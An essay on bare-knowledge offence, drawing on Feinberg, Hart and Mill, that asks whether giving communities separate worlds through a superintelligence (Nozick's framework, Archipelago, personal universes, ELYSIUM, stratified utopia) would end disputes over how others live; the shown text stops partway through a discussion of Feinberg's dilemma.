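# Bare-knowledge offence, and whether physical separation ends conflicts over how others live

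## What bare-knowledge offence is

Bare-knowledge offence is distress at merely knowing or believing that certain conduct goes on somewhere, without witnessing it or being affected by it in any other way. Suppose that community A has a practice that community B condemns, such as a sexual custom, a way of treating the dead, or eating meat. The people of A keep it to themselves and nobody in B ever sees it, but B's members are upset to know that it happens. Does their distress give them any claim to have the practice stopped? The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought in the 1960s that it could not, since a liberty to do only what nobody minds would be worth very little. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the problem at length in *Offense to Others* (1985). It arises again in proposals that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every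 task, should give each group a world of its own, because the groups could still quarrel over what they knew of each other's lives, though over nothing else.

Most of the vocabulary comes from Feinberg's *Offense to Others*, the second of four volumes on what the criminal law may forbid. John Stuart Mill had accepted only harm to others as a ground for restricting liberty, and Feinberg added offence. His offence principle, quoted in full in Simpson's *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (2018), holds that it is "always a good reason" for a criminal prohibition that it would probably prevent serious offence to people other than the actor, provided that probably no other means would work equally well without doing more damage to other values. Feinberg granted that stronger reasons would often outweigh this one.

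Offence here covers more than it does in ordinary speech. Feinberg treated offended states as the mental counterpart of bodily discomfort, in that everyone dislikes them but they do not hurt. His list, reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), includes disgust, shock, boredom, irritation, shame, guilt, embarrassment, anxiety, frustration, merely unpleasant sensations, and some forms of anger and fear. He also had a stricter sense, which Cohen-Almagor (2020) adopts in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*. In that sense, people take offence when they suffer a disliked state of mind, attribute it to someone else's wrongful conduct, and resent that person for it. B's members plainly take offence in this sense. Offence in both senses has to be felt. Simpson contrasts it with harm, which for Feinberg is a wrongful setback to someone's interests and can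 happen without that person ever noticing.

### The bus ride and the balancing test

To find out which offences might justify a law, Feinberg asked the reader to imagine riding a crowded bus to an important appointment. A series of passengers get on, none of whom harms the reader. All thirty-one stories, in six groups, appear in the lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023). One passenger scratches his fingernails down a slate and refuses to stop. Another spits into an American flag, blows his nose on it and shines his shoes with it. Angry mourners rip open a coffin and hammer at the dead man's face. Other passengers are naked, copulate or eat their own vomit at a picnic. A friendly bore will not let anyone read a newspaper, and a man leers menacingly while juggling a toy hand grenade.

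The bus setting matters a good deal because the other seats are full and the passenger has somewhere to be, so getting off would be a real inconvenience. As Simpson explains it, Feinberg objects to such conduct because it "commandeers one's attention from the outside", much as a stench or a piercing noise would, and so takes away some of the passenger's freedom. This argument allowed Feinberg to present a law against offensive conduct as a liberal one. Once off the bus, the passenger would no longer be bothered by the fingernails. The mourners are a harder case, because someone who only heard about them the next day might still be upset, and not by the noise or the mess. Most of the thirty-one stories depend on the passenger being stuck next to something, but a few would still be somewhat offensive to someone who only heard about them.

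Even on the bus Feinberg did not want to criminalise everything unpleasant. He borrowed a method of weighing from the law of private nuisance, which deals with things like noisy neighbours. Brubaker, in *Offense to Others*, a 1986 review that carries the same title as the book, sets out what goes on each side of the scales. For the seriousness of the offence, a legislator considers:

- its magnitude, meaning how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people feel it;
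- how easily people could avoid it;
- whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily.

Against this the legislator sets the reasonableness of the conduct:

- its importance to the person doing it;
- its value to society;
- the nature of the locality;
- whether the person has other, less offensive ways of doing it;
- whether the motives include spite or malice.

*Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) uses pornography to illustrate how avoidability and alternatives are two sides of one consideration. Pornography offends less seriously if people have to go to an adult cinema to see it, and a rule that restricts it to such places is easier to accept because exhibitors can still show it somewhere. Free expression counts as socially valuable in its own right. There is also a presumption in favour of liberty, so offence that only slightly outweighed the benefit would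 not be enough for a ban.

Feinberg deliberately left off his list whether the offended people are right to take offence. He thought it reasonable to prohibit conduct that has hardly any value and predictably causes intense offence to virtually everyone, even if their sensibilities are unreasonable. Simester and von Hirsch think this would allow far too many prohibitions. A stranger's Day-Glo orange tie may irritate someone, they argue, but the stranger has done nothing wrong by wearing it, and criminal punishment treats people as wrongdoers. They would require a valid reason for objecting in addition to the affront. They also have a practical worry that, under Feinberg's test, a public that grew less tolerant could in principle get begging banned just by becoming irritated enough.

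Most of the factors in the test favour A. The practice is central to how A's people live, it goes on in their own locality, they bear B no malice, and they have already moved it to where B cannot see it. A and B will never agree on its social value. The magnitude of the offence favours B and could be very large, since a whole community feels the distress and may go on feeling it for as long as the practice lasts. It is much less clear how to score avoidability. That factor makes good sense for passengers who might look away or change seats, but B's members are troubled by what they know, and although they can easily avoid seeing the practice, they can't avoid knowing about it.

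### Profound offence

Feinberg called this kind of case profound offence and defined it by contrast with mere nuisance. A nuisance has to be perceived directly. It affronts the senses or lower sensibilities of people who think of themselves as its victims, and they call the conduct wrong because it makes them feel bad. With profound offence, the mere idea of the conduct is enough, so looking away does not help, and people feel bad because they think the conduct is wrong. In Brubaker's summary, the feeling is deeper than even a gross annoyance, yet it is impersonal, because the offended are defending a moral standard and do not claim that anyone has wronged them.

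This difference in the order of explanation is, I think it fair to say of the whole distinction, the part with the most consequences.

B's distress depends entirely on a moral belief, so it should fade if B is persuaded that A's practice is innocent. The bus passenger's teeth, by contrast, will clench at the scratching of a slate even if the passenger is convinced that the scratching is innocent.

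Feinberg's examples vary in how closely they resemble B. In one, American Nazis strut down the main street of a town where an aged survivor of a Nazi death camp lives. In another, women miners discover that someone has bored peepholes through the wall of their shower room. The survivor and the miners have grievances of their own, since the Nazis despise people like the survivor and the peepholes exposed the miners themselves. The example nearest to B is the principled vegetarian, to whom the mere presence of a meat eater in the community may be as painful as a blow to the face, even though the meat eater is not doing anything to the vegetarian.

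Cohen-Almagor adds cases from public life. In 2001 the conductor Daniel Barenboim wanted to perform Wagner at the Israel Festival. Wagner was an antisemite, and the Nazis played his music at their ceremonies. Barenboim agreed that nobody should have to listen to Wagner against their will, and would have kept the music out of concerts for regular subscribers. Holocaust survivors still protested, and the festival's management decided against the performance. Cohen-Almagor says that merely knowing someone was playing Wagner in the country would greatly offend survivors. In 2005 a Danish newspaper published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. Many Muslims who had never read the paper were deeply offended, and nearly 250 people died in the unrest.

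Bare knowledge can evidently move large numbers of people. But a festival and a newspaper are both directed at a public, and the people they offended could find a message in them about their own place in the world. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024), the philosopher Emily McTernan holds that people take offence when they see someone as ignoring, mistaking or attacking their standing. A's people are not telling B anything, so on this account it is doubtful that B's reaction is offence at all, and indignation might be a better word. Feinberg's broader usage is more convenient for A and B because it leaves open what the feeling is about.

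### The four parts of B's complaint

When B complains about A, several different things may be bothering its members at once:

- exposure, which is having to see, hear or smell the practice, as on the bus;
- material effects, which are whatever the practice does to B's lives apart from their feelings about it, such as spreading a disease or raising their taxes;
- distress at knowing, which is bare-knowledge offence itself;
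- moral objection, which is the judgement that the practice is wrong and ought not to happen.

Distress and moral objection are the hardest to separate, because in profound offence the distress comes from the objection. One way to do so is to imagine a pill that would remove the distress but leave B's moral beliefs unchanged. If B's members took the pill, and suffered no exposure or material effects either, any remaining wish for A to stop would be the moral residue.

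B may object because it believes the practice wrongs someone in A, such as a child, who would then have a grievance even though nobody in B does. Or B may believe that the practice is evil without wronging anyone in particular. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, called evils of this second kind free-floating and gave defaming the long dead as a possible example. He did not commit himself to the existence of such evils, but claimed that if they exist, the criminal law should leave them alone because nobody needs protection from them.

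Legal moralists disagree. They hold that the immorality of conduct can justify prohibiting it even if it harms and offends no one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*. They generally accept that other considerations can override this reason, and the judge Patrick Devlin, Hart's opponent in the 1960s, gave considerable weight to privacy and liberty. So a legal moralist in B could believe that A's practice is wrong and that wrongness is a proper concern of the law, but still conclude that the law should not interfere with A.

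### Four degrees of separation

A can be separated from B in four ways, from least to most separate. In the first, A's people live in the same town as B but keep the practice out of sight. In the second, they live in another territory, across a border and under their own laws. In the third, they live in a separate world, which is a territory, habitat or simulation where a superintelligence prevents all unwanted contact between inhabitants and outsiders. The fourth is an unknowable world, which is a separate world that outsiders cannot find out about. In the table, "removed" means that the separation takes away that part of the complaint by definition, and "open" means that that part may remain.

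| Where A lives | Exposure | Material effects | Distress at knowing | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of sight | removed | open | open | open |
| Another territory | removed | open, often smaller | open | open |
| Separate world | removed | removed | open | open |
| Unknowable world | removed | removed | removed only if B suspects nothing | open |

Keeping the practice out of sight is enough to deal with nearly everything on the bus, provided that people also keep quiet about it. Feinberg imagined a neon sign advertising cannibalism, bestiality and incest, with prices. Passers-by could not avoid seeing the sign, even if the conduct stayed indoors, and Brubaker reports that Feinberg would have allowed the law to act against conduct so obtrusively advertised.

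A border usually reduces the material effects without ending them. Smoke and disease still cross it, and B's teenagers may cross it too if they find A's way of life attractive. This makes complaints between neighbouring communities hard to interpret, because people who object only because they think a practice is wicked can nearly always point to a side effect as well, and may sincerely believe that it is their reason for objecting.

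In a separate world they could no longer do so, because nothing that happens in A reaches B except the knowledge that it happens. The remaining material question is how much matter and energy A's world uses that B might have had, but B could ask the same about a world full of people it admired. B's remaining complaints against the practice itself are distress at knowing about it and moral objection to it. People disagree about whether these weaken with distance and, if they don't, whether they should count for anything.

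Making A's world unknowable to B may not end B's distress, because although offence has to be felt, belief can cause the feeling without knowledge. If B's members know that the superintelligence grants hidden worlds to whoever asks, they may assume that A's practice is flourishing in one of them, and imagine it as worse than it is. To be sure of sparing them this distress, the superintelligence would have to keep them ignorant of the whole arrangement, and they might have objected to that too if asked beforehand. Their moral objection to the practice does not depend on what they know. If the practice wrongs a child in A, it continues to wrong that child after B can no longer find out.

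## The view that separation ends the conflict

The people who propose separate worlds mostly expect B's complaint to shrink to very little once B no longer has to live alongside A. They point to how much A and B share now. Neighbours share streets and airwaves, so A's customs reach B's children whether or not anyone in A intends it. They share a legislature, so a law that permits A's practice also permits B's teenagers to take it up. They share a budget, so B may end up paying for schools that teach what it detests. Under these conditions, anyone who wants their own way of life to survive has good reason to care how the neighbours live.

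In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes trying to diet while his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of free donuts in the doctors' lounge. Nobody forced him to eat them, but he kept doing so, and his diet suffered. He distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which lets a government stop only violence and theft, from a loose one, which also lets it act against indirect damage such as tobacco advertising or the erosion of trust. He thinks hardly anyone will settle for the strict principle, because some indirect damage is real, but that the loose one brings back all the old fights. One side wants to ban gay marriage because it will supposedly spread disease, the other wants to ban private schools because religious ones will supposedly turn out bigots, and neither ever persuades the other.

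If A and B live apart, nobody has to win these arguments. A's donuts can't tempt B, so B doesn't need to establish how much harm they do. Alexander's precedent is religious toleration, which allowed Catholics and Protestants to live under one government without first settling which of them was right. Part of the old hostility was presumably defensive. A sect that expects its rivals to ban it has a motive to ban them first, and a guarantee against both bans removes that motive. So there is some reason to hope that separation would also reduce the hostility itself. B's hostility may largely be a sensible response to sharing a society with A, in which case how bitterly they quarrel today is poor evidence of how much B would mind A living in another galaxy.

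### Worlds that people can leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its most exact form in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rest of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract and does nothing else. Nozick wanted to show that such a state could be inspiring as well as just. Traditional utopias describe one best society, but people disagree about what is best, so he looked for a definition of utopia that did not require them to agree. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reconstructs it as a thought experiment:

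1. Someone imagines a world together with the people in it, and that world comes into being.
2. Everyone in the new world has the same power. They can stay where they are, or imagine a world they would like better and go to live there.
3. The inhabitants of that next world can do the same, and so on.
4. A world is stable when none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would itself be stable.

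The person who imagines a world may not dictate what its inhabitants want. Otherwise any world could be stable, because its creator could imagine inhabitants who prefer it to all others. Under this rule, if someone imagines a kingdom with himself as king, his subjects will probably leave. For Nozick, a utopia is a stable world, meaning one that every member judges to be the best available. There will be many utopias. If A and B rank different worlds first, they cannot share a utopia, but each can have its own.

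In real life, communities take the place of Nozick's imagined worlds, but Bader points out two differences. First, moving is hard. A family may stay in a community it dislikes because leaving would mean losing its house, a job and its friends, so a community can be stable without being anybody's utopia. Second, Bader writes that "while possible worlds are isolated, associations impinge on each other." Real communities can invade one another or stop their people from leaving, which is impossible in the imagined worlds. Nozick therefore needs a framework, a central body that protects communities from one another and lets people move between them. He thought the minimal state could do this. A superintelligence could bring real life much closer to the thought experiment by removing almost all the difficulty of moving and keeping communities isolated, as the imagined worlds already are.

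The inhabitants of those worlds, however, compare only worlds that they might live in. When B's members leave for a better one, A's practice continues in the world they left, and whether they mind makes no difference under the definition. Bader says explicitly that the framework can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community but not their external preferences, which are preferences about how other people live or fare, because these conflict with one another. If A wants to eat meat and B wants nobody to eat it, no arrangement satisfies both, though each can have the food it likes at its own table. Since a utopia has to be best for everyone in it, he excludes external preferences.

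Nozick discussed people who care how others live. He called some utopians missionary, because they hope to persuade everyone to join their kind of community, and others imperialistic, because they would force everyone into it. Imperialists may still have a community run on their own principles, so long as they don't conquer anyone else's. Bader notes that they would not want to belong to any other community, although they would like theirs to exist in a universe where everybody agreed with them. Nozick replies that "you can't satisfy everybody", especially people who will be dissatisfied unless somebody else is dissatisfied.

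This is a fair answer to a would-be conqueror, but B may have no wish to conquer anyone. The answer leaves out B's wish because it clashes with A's, but a clash does not make a wish weak or unreasonable. Every community can therefore be a utopia in Nozick's sense while B remains thoroughly upset about A. Bader also shows that if the authorities killed everyone who was dissatisfied, or brainwashed them into liking where they were, the remaining communities would all count as utopias under this definition. A superintelligence instructed only to make every world stable could use either method.

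Nozick also argued that nobody knows enough to say which kind of community suits which people, so they should be allowed to experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, this gives even an imperialist some reason to hold back, because the vision he wants to force on everyone may be mistaken. The entry also describes a short 1978 essay in which Nozick observed that only about six percent of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz. He suspected that socialists were tempted to impose their way of life because they sensed that too few people would volunteer for it. If he was right, some people who seem to object to how others live mainly want more company in their own way of life. A superintelligence might find it easier to provide that company than to bring about agreement.

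### Many islands, one government

Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found communities that show only wholesome films. Social-justice activists found others where every film has strong minority characters, and people who want to lose weight found some where nobody may leave donuts lying open. A central government, UniGov, then does a few things for all of them:

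- It bans war between communities and keeps a joint army to enforce the ban.
- It stops spillovers, such as carbon emissions that would damage other islands.
- It prevents "memetic contamination", which means that no community may broadcast to another that does not want to listen.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and uses overwhelming force against any community that tries to keep them.
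- It makes every child take a class about the other communities and how to reach them.

A superintelligence could easily do what the wizard does in the story, though the story has no AI in it. In 2014, Alexander did not think Archipelago was practical, because there was no empty frontier and people seldom move for political reasons even when they can. Americans threaten to leave for Canada and then stay where their friends, families and jobs are. A superintelligence could open up new territory and move a whole circle of friends at once.

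Together, the rules on spillovers and broadcasts would end B's exposure to A's practice and remove most of the practice's material effects on B. They would not stop B from knowing about it, and the rule on exit more or less guarantees that B will. A girl who grows up as an atheist lesbian in a Christian community can leave only if she has heard that there is somewhere to go, so UniGov teaches B's children about A in school. Aaron Aggarwal describes the general difficulty in a section he wrote for Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (2026). The filters and closed borders that protect a community's culture from outsiders also trap its members and stop them learning from anyone else, so a community becomes more like a prison as it becomes safer from takeover. He considers it an open question whether a defence could be selective enough to avoid both takeover and imprisonment.

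Alexander tells people who mind what happens on the next island that a group that wants to go off and do its own thing, without harming anyone else, should be allowed to. He also hopes that the islanders would grow proud of the Archipelago itself, as the institution that lets each community stay distinctive, and would see communities they dislike as rivals within a larger whole.

His own examples make this view look a little optimistic. A Canadian province tried to deny accreditation to a conservative Christian law school, for no better reason, he thought, than distaste. A Reuters article attacked libertarians for wanting to build floating settlements far out at sea. Neither is a pure case of bare-knowledge offence, because a law school's graduates go on to practise among everyone else, and the Reuters writer feared that the libertarians really hoped to remake society on land. Still, both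 groups asked to be left alone and met with opposition.

UniGov also takes sides on some questions. Its strict laws on child-rearing apply on every island, because Alexander thinks that a child may be too young or too frightened to use the right of exit. So B may well get its way if it objects to how A treats its children, but UniGov won't intervene if B objects to what A's adults do with one another. Somebody has to decide which objections become rules for everyone, and A and B may disagree about that too.

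### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) arrived at the idea of separate worlds through the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence with humanity. He writes that this would require finding out what each person values, combining those values into something acceptable to everyone, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that somebody will solve the first step, but he thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting among the results that support this.

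Yampolskiy proposes leaving that step out. Each person would get an Individual Simulated Universe, which a superintelligence would keep adjusting to fit that person's values. People could enter it as software copies of themselves, or in their own bodies while robots looked after their physical needs. Inside, they could have danger or comfort, and be a king, a slave or a villain. Two people who wanted to live together could share a universe, though it would suit each of them somewhat less well, and they could later "divorce". A superintelligence would also act as the operating system of physical reality, allocating resources to the universes and keeping them secure. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of these universes.

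A universe like this could remove more of B's complaint than an island could. An island has real people on it, and A may be mistreating some of them. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants of a personal universe could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. A practice that would wrong a real child would then wrong no child, and B could object only that the practice is evil in itself. B would have to trust that the inhabitants have no experiences, since by definition it could not tell this from their behaviour. Zombies could also give Nozick's socialist as many comrades as he likes, although a sincere missionary would presumably want to convert real people.

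In his conclusion Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is better for every agent "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents". In other words, everyone gains except people who want others to get less of what they value. This exception covers sadists and people who are happy only when they have more than everyone else. It does not obviously cover B, because B has nothing against A's people getting what they want. If A's people lost their taste for the practice and took up something innocent, B would be delighted to see them get as much of it as they liked. But if the exception does not cover B, the claim is false of B, because B's members could have a universe that suited them in every detail and still want the practice to stop.

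On a broader reading of the exception, B does value worse outcomes for A, since A would be less satisfied if the practice stopped. The exception would then cover every vegetarian who wants other people to give up meat, and anyone else whose morality extends to what strangers do. Leaving out so many people is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's claim that under the proposal "virtually everyone can be happy".

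Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy discusses agents with extreme preferences, who may want to prevent others from running their own lives and may try to hack or sabotage the universes. He treats them as a security problem and expects physical reality to be easier to defend once most people have moved out of it. He may well be right, but good security would only stop B from acting on its objection, and B would still object. He also thinks it would probably be best if people forgot that they were in a simulation, which might incidentally keep B from knowing about A at all.

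### How much conflict comes from living close together

None of the proposals so far satisfies people who mind how others live elsewhere. Nozick's definition leaves out their external preferences, Alexander asks them to be tolerant, and Yampolskiy makes an exception of at least some of them. This is reasonable if such people are few or don't mind very much, since no political arrangement pleases everyone and one that ended nearly all conflict would be an enormous success. It is much less reasonable if a large part of humanity cares deeply about what goes on elsewhere. The case for separation therefore rests on an empirical claim about how much conflict comes from living close together.

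Roko (2024) makes the claim openly in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ELYSIUM is short for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person would have an AI advocate that works out what they would want after more thought and with better information, and builds a utopia to match. People would control separate places, but could pool their resources to live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, forbidding unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon, and other AIs would check for aggression. Roko suggests that an AI-assisted negotiation might settle the full set of rules when the system starts up.

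Roko argues that most human conflicts are "conflicts of proximity" or crimes of opportunity. People who live in extreme isolation need little policing, and people rarely start a stalking vendetta against somebody on another continent. Some people have preferences about the whole universe, but Roko claims the real world shows that these are "a smaller thing" than the wish for a volcano lair of one's own.

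This is plausible for crime, but it is weaker evidence about B, because distance could produce the same calm in two ways. People may stop caring about what happens far away, or they may still care but be unable to do anything about it. A villager who is furious about a custom on another continent commits no more crimes there than one who has never thought about it. If a superintelligence governed every world, the furious villager would for the first time have someone to ask who could stop the custom. Peace between distant strangers today may therefore make external preferences look weaker than they are, while quarrels between neighbours may make them look stronger than they are, for the reasons Alexander gives. Neither kind of observation shows how strong B would be if nothing were at stake except the practice itself.

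Even if nearly everyone cares more about having a volcano lair than about what others do in theirs, the comparison doesn't show that separation would end the conflict. Once ELYSIUM gives people their lairs, much of what they still want will concern other people, and they will have unlimited time to think about it. The weaker preference can then become the main thing they argue about.

Roko half expects this, and thinks the likelier trouble in ELYSIUM is that people will start haggling over what universal rights they have in each other's utopias. The post's present-day example is that a few people with a lot of leverage can get "diverse" characters put into every video game. This implies that a small number of people with strong external preferences can matter a great deal if they have the leverage. Roko believes that most conflict could become a much easier negotiation over who gets how many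 resources, but admits having no fully satisfactory answer for the rest, which "could get messy". One suggestion in the discussion is that objectors might burn their own resources to stop something in another utopia. Thomas Cederborg, a commenter, objected that this would let people destroy their enemies while giving up few of their own resources.

The baseline rules are also harder to draw than the torture example suggests. A utopia in ELYSIUM, unlike a universe of zombies, may contain newly made minds that can suffer. Roko expects most people to want a utopia full of other people who rank below them, and discusses a man who fills his volcano lair with adoring female companions. They consent to being there, but they could have had better lives elsewhere. Banning their creation would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed, and would disappoint the man. Roko finds no clear boundary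 between this and abuse, and falls back on informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a being's existence is miserable. B may well think that consent counts for little when somebody made the mind that gives it. Physical separation does not settle that disagreement, because it is about how the man treats his companions.

### Dividing the cosmos by values

Another proposal divides the universe between values instead of people. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the same forum, distinguishes two kinds of value that one person can hold. Mundane values, such as going to parties, raising children and being admired by one's friends, concern the here and now and need only human-sized quantities of anything. Exotic values, such as maximising the total amount of wellbeing, have no natural limit, and a distant galaxy serves them as well as a near one. The essay proposes giving the Earth and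 its surroundings to mundane values and nearly everything else to exotic ones. Society on Earth would go on much as it does today, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Shells of increasingly strange worlds would lie further out, and the outermost might contain no conscious beings.

The attraction is that nobody gives up much. A footnote illustrates this with a small calculation. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* their share of distant resources. Each side cares a hundred times more about one kind of resource than the other:

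- mundane satisfaction = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic satisfaction = *x* + 100*y*

If the two sides split everything equally, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. Standard theories of bargaining lead to the second division. The essay argues that a free market would too, as would a single superintelligence that carried out humanity's considered wishes, because both tend to give resources to whoever values them most. The superintelligence would not have to impose the division on anyone, but the essay calls for firewalls to keep information about the outer shells from reaching the inner ones.

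These formulas contain no external preferences. Suppose that the mundane side condemns what the exotic side does in the distant galaxies, and loses *c* points if it happens in all of them, or half of *c* if it happens in half of them. An equal split is now worth 50.5 − *c*/2 to the mundane side, and the stratified division is worth 100 − *c*. It still gains from stratification as long as *c* is below 99, so it would refuse the deal only if its objection mattered to it about as much as having the whole Earth. If it instead loses a fixed amount when the practice happens anywhere at all, the loss is the same under either division. It should then still accept stratification, but it will be just as unhappy about the practice as before. Stratification can therefore be a good bargain for the mundane side without ending its complaint, because no region of the universe would satisfy the wish that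 nobody anywhere should do a certain thing.

The author of *Stratified Utopia* is cautious about the whole idea and puts its likelihood at about 5 percent. The figure comes from multiplying the odds of four premises:

| Premise | Odds |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values both have a comparable say | 50% |
| The two still want different resources when the division takes place | 45% |
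| The division lasts | 30% |

The third premise, resource compatibility, is the one that matters for B. The main doubt the essay raises about it is that mundane values might become greedy. For example, someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours might start acquiring galaxies.

A commenter raised a difficulty closer to B's. Some people regard wild nature as a pit of suffering, while others would regard a world completely managed by AI as a kind of torture for everyone in it, and the commenter asked how the two could compromise. The author replied that resource compatibility is a contingent claim about the values people actually hold. People appalled by suffering in nature usually care about suffering on the largest scale, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth. This helps to keep the peace on Earth but worsens the conflict over the galaxies. Someone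 who wants as little suffering as possible anywhere will care most about what other people do with those galaxies, since nearly all potential suffering would occur in them. The author also imagined a person who cares only whether there is any suffering on Earth, and admitted to having no good answer for that case beyond the belief that it is rare.

The same exchange brings up a conflict that separation cannot end, even though it is over land, the kind of conflict separation ought to handle best. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. A superintelligence could give each group a perfect copy of the site, but *Stratified Utopia* itself observes that attachments of this kind are to the actual place, so more land would not help.

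### A waypoint instead of a partition

Ramsahoye thinks that among people who write about life after advanced AI, something like Nozick's many utopias has come closest to being the consensus on what a good future would look like. He also takes seriously the cultures that would still want everyone to live as they do. Some of them might accept a territory of their own as better than nothing. Others might only pretend to, and he notes that wanting to take over the world without being able to may make them unhappy. He would contain such cultures with defensive technology. If the defences proved too weak, peace would depend on removing the cultures most opposed to it, since he thinks the others would have to exclude them from the arrangement or even eliminate them.

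In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a different goal, which he calls viatopia. It is an intermediate state of society from which people are likely to reach a future close to the best possible one, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to educating a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but will be better placed to choose after finishing school. A viatopia would have great material wealth, very little risk of catastrophe and good ways of making bargains. It would also help people reflect on what they value while many different futures remained open. MacAskill distrusts finished designs because past generations were sure they knew what a perfect society was like, and most of their utopias now look dreadful.

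The contrast with the other proposals is partly a matter of degree. Nozick's communities are also experiments, people can leave Alexander's islands, and a personal universe changes with its owner. But a final partition would require somebody to decide who gets which part of the universe and which baseline rules apply everywhere, at a time when people may be badly wrong about both. Ramsahoye therefore puts viatopia first, then a world of many utopias, and possibly a later stage in which cultures converge.

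Under a partition, B must accept A's practice for as long as A's world lasts, which could be billions of years. In a viatopia, B can still hope to persuade A to stop, and might itself come to see nothing wrong with the practice. But it is unclear whether A may continue the practice while everyone deliberates. If it may, B's members will be as upset during that time as they were at the start.

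## The view that distress at bare knowledge gives no claim

Several liberal philosophers would say that B's distress is unfortunate but gives it no claim against A, and gave it none even when the two communities lived on the same street. If they are right, people who propose separate worlds are trying to end a complaint that B was never entitled to make. The arguments for this view differ, and some prove less than others.

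### Mill and the thief

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill replies that there is "no parity" between a person's attachment to his own opinion and somebody else's offence at it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

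The comparison doesn't prove much, because the thief's desire counts for nothing only because the purse belongs to somebody else. If B already agreed that A's way of life belongs to A in the same sense, there would be no dispute. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, points to a better argument in the same essay, which appeals to consistency. Mill imagined a country whose Muslim majority bans the eating of pork. The majority find the practice revolting and sincerely believe that God abhors it, so their feelings are neither weak nor insincere. Mill thought that the only tenable ground for condemning the ban was that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. But people who rely on that ground must also give up any bans of their own that rest only on disgust. Otherwise they are using what he called "the logic of persecutors", who claim that they may persecute others because they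 are right, and that others, being wrong, must not persecute them.

This argument applies to A and B without reference to ownership. B surely does something that a third community can't bear to think about. If distress alone entitles B to have A's practice stopped, it entitles the third community to have B's stopped too. But a community that is certain it is right and will stay in the majority could accept that risk, and consistency gives it no reason to back down.

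According to Ten, Mill gave no weight to distress at merely knowing how others live. Critics had often read Mill as saying that only conduct with no effect on anybody else should be free. Robert Paul Wolff objected that hardly anything would qualify, since even having a Catholic neighbour may pain a devout Calvinist. Ten replies that Mill knew this. Mill conceded that people's private conduct affects others, sometimes seriously, but held that certain effects are never a reason to interfere. If a man's extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, society may punish him for failing his family, but not for the extravagance.

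J. C. Rees had tried to make this less drastic by distinguishing between affecting people and affecting their interests. On that reading, B's distress would affect its members but not their interests. But Rees thought that people's interests depend partly on what their society recognises as interests. Ten points out that this would give the decision back to the majority whose power Mill wanted to limit. B's society might well recognise an interest in living in a universe without A's practice.

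So Ten prefers the drastic reading, and accepts that it is hard to reconcile with Mill's utilitarianism, since utilitarians normally count every pain, whatever its cause. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, thinks the two are easier to reconcile. Mill valued moral confrontation because it shatters complacency and so leads to progress, and Waldron concludes that he must have regarded moral distress as a positive good. If so, separation might even do harm, because a superintelligence that kept all news of A from B would spare B's members distress but also take away an occasion to wonder whether they were right.

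### Hart on liberty and objection

Hart argued in 1963 that if people had a right to be protected from the distress of believing that others are doing wrong, it would be hard to see why they should not also be protected from the distress of believing that others are doing things they don't want done. Punishing people for causing either kind of distress is in effect punishing them because somebody objects. Brubaker quotes Hart's conclusion that the only liberty left would be to do "those things to which no one seriously objects", a liberty Hart called nugatory.

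B could try to stop this at the first step by asking for protection from moral distress only. That would give people little more liberty, because almost every way of life includes something that another group sincerely thinks wicked, such as eating animals, charging interest or letting women preach. Separate worlds would make the problem worse, because the more varied the worlds a superintelligence allowed, the more people would find to object to, and a right to be spared moral distress would forbid most of that variety.

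This is a strong argument against giving B a veto, but a much weaker one against giving B's distress some weight, since a legislature could do that and still permit most things that people object to. Feinberg did give offence some weight, so he needed a further argument.

### Feinberg's dilemma

In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reprints, Feinberg says that anyone who would punish people for unwitnessed and harmless activities must either apply the offence principle or tacitly appeal to "the illiberal principle of legal moralism".

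If B chooses the offence principle, its distress is subject to Feinberg's balancing test, where he expected it to fare badly. A practice behind closed doors doesn't seize anybody's attention the way the passengers' behaviour on the bus does. A's people also have no less offensive alternative. The law can require a couple on a bus to wait until they get home, but A's people are already at home, so it could only require them to stop.

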